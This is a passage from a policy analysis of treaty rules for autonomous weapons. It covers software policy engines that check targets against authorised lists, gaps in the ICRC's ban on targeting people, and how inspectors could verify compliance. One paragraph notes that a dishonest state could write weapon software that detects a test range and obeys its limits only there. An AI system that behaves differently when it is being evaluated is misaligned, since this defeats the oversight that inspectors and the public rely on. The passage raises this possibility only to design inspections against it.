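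| No unpredictable weapons | The software matches the version that lawyers reviewed | The reviewed version was itself unpredictable |

AULA's call-home clause, a rule for lost contact, has a close precedent in the 1907 Hague convention on sea mines. The convention required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them.

An engine can only compare a label with a list, and cannot judge whether something is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's examples of such objectives are fairly easy to list: weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Army lorries that look like civilian ones, and radars that serve both military and civilian air traffic, are harder to list. An armoured ambulance may have the same hull as a personnel carrier, yet the law protects it.

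An object that correctly matches a weapon's target profile may still not be a lawful target. A tank displayed as a monument in a town square looks like any other tank, but destroying it would offer no military advantage. Requiring a warm engine would exclude the monument, but it would also exclude every enemy tank that has been parked overnight. The commander or the treaty's negotiators should decide whether to accept that loss, so that an engineer doesn't have to decide while writing the code.

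The ban on targeting people is easy to enforce in its simplest form. Under default deny, a target list with no profile for people blocks an attack on anyone the software correctly labels as a person. The ban does not cover people inside permitted objects. The mine treaty likewise does not cover mines designed for vehicles, although vehicles have drivers. The ICRC's wording also depends on what triggers the attack, so a weapon that recognises tanks could kill their crews without breaking the ban.

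Some target profiles fall between these cases because they describe an object but in practice match a person. A rider makes up much of a motorcycle's outline, and a missile that homes in on a hand-held radio's signal will kill whoever is carrying it. The ICRC's text covers weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, which arguably includes such a missile, but an engine cannot test whether a weapon is being "used" that way. A clearer rule would exclude any profile that a person on foot or on a motorcycle could match.

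The engine needs a separate check for people near a permitted object. It could refuse to fire if a detector found anyone in the open within reach of the explosion. This would protect civilians walking past a tank, and perhaps a crew that had climbed out to surrender. It would also let enemy infantry protect a tank by standing next to it. Some armed forces may not accept this, since the law does not require an attacker to spare soldiers who are still fighting.

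The detector would miss a family in the house next door, and commanders might take the lack of a detection as proof that nobody was there. Article 36 has the same worry about weapons that recognise ambulances. A detection should therefore count as a reason to refuse an attack, but the lack of one should never count as a reason to permit it.

### Checking compliance when the limit is software

A treaty needs a way to verify that these checks exist. Turkey told the other delegations on 4 September that nothing in the experts' text should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Other military powers would probably also resist sharing them. The chair's definition makes inspection even harder, because an inspector would have to show that a program lacks a capability, not just that nobody has used it.

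A separate policy engine would make this less of an obstacle. The valuable secrets are in the software that recognises targets. The engine only compares a class, a position and a time with a signed list, so it contains very little worth stealing. A state could publish the engine's code and keep the lists and the rest of the software private. Inspectors would still have to examine the wiring to confirm that nothing else can close the firing circuit, and they would need some assurance that the weapon still carries the same engine after the inspection.

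Physical limits are easier to confirm than software limits. A drone with fuel for 40 kilometres cannot attack a city 200 kilometres away, whatever its software permits. A missile that can sense only radar transmissions cannot detect a person by sight. States that want to show good faith could choose sensors that cannot detect people, though this would rule out cameras, which many cheap drones rely on.

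Inspectors could also test a weapon without seeing its code. On a test range, they could place targets just outside the permitted area and dummies of people inside it, then watch whether the weapon tried to attack any of them. Confirming a low failure rate would take hundreds of trials. A dishonest state could write software that recognises the test range and follows the limits more closely there, so the inspectors should choose the place and the targets themselves.

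Outsiders can often tell where and when a weapon exploded, and wreckage may identify what it hit. If the state had sealed the commander's authorisation before the attack, as in the ICRAC proposal, investigators could compare it with this evidence. A crater 3 kilometres outside the authorised rectangle, or a strike an hour after the authorisation expired, would be strong evidence that the limit had failed. A destroyed truck inside the rectangle would be harder to interpret, because investigators could not tell from the wreck which target profile the truck had matched or whether the army had already given the truck back.
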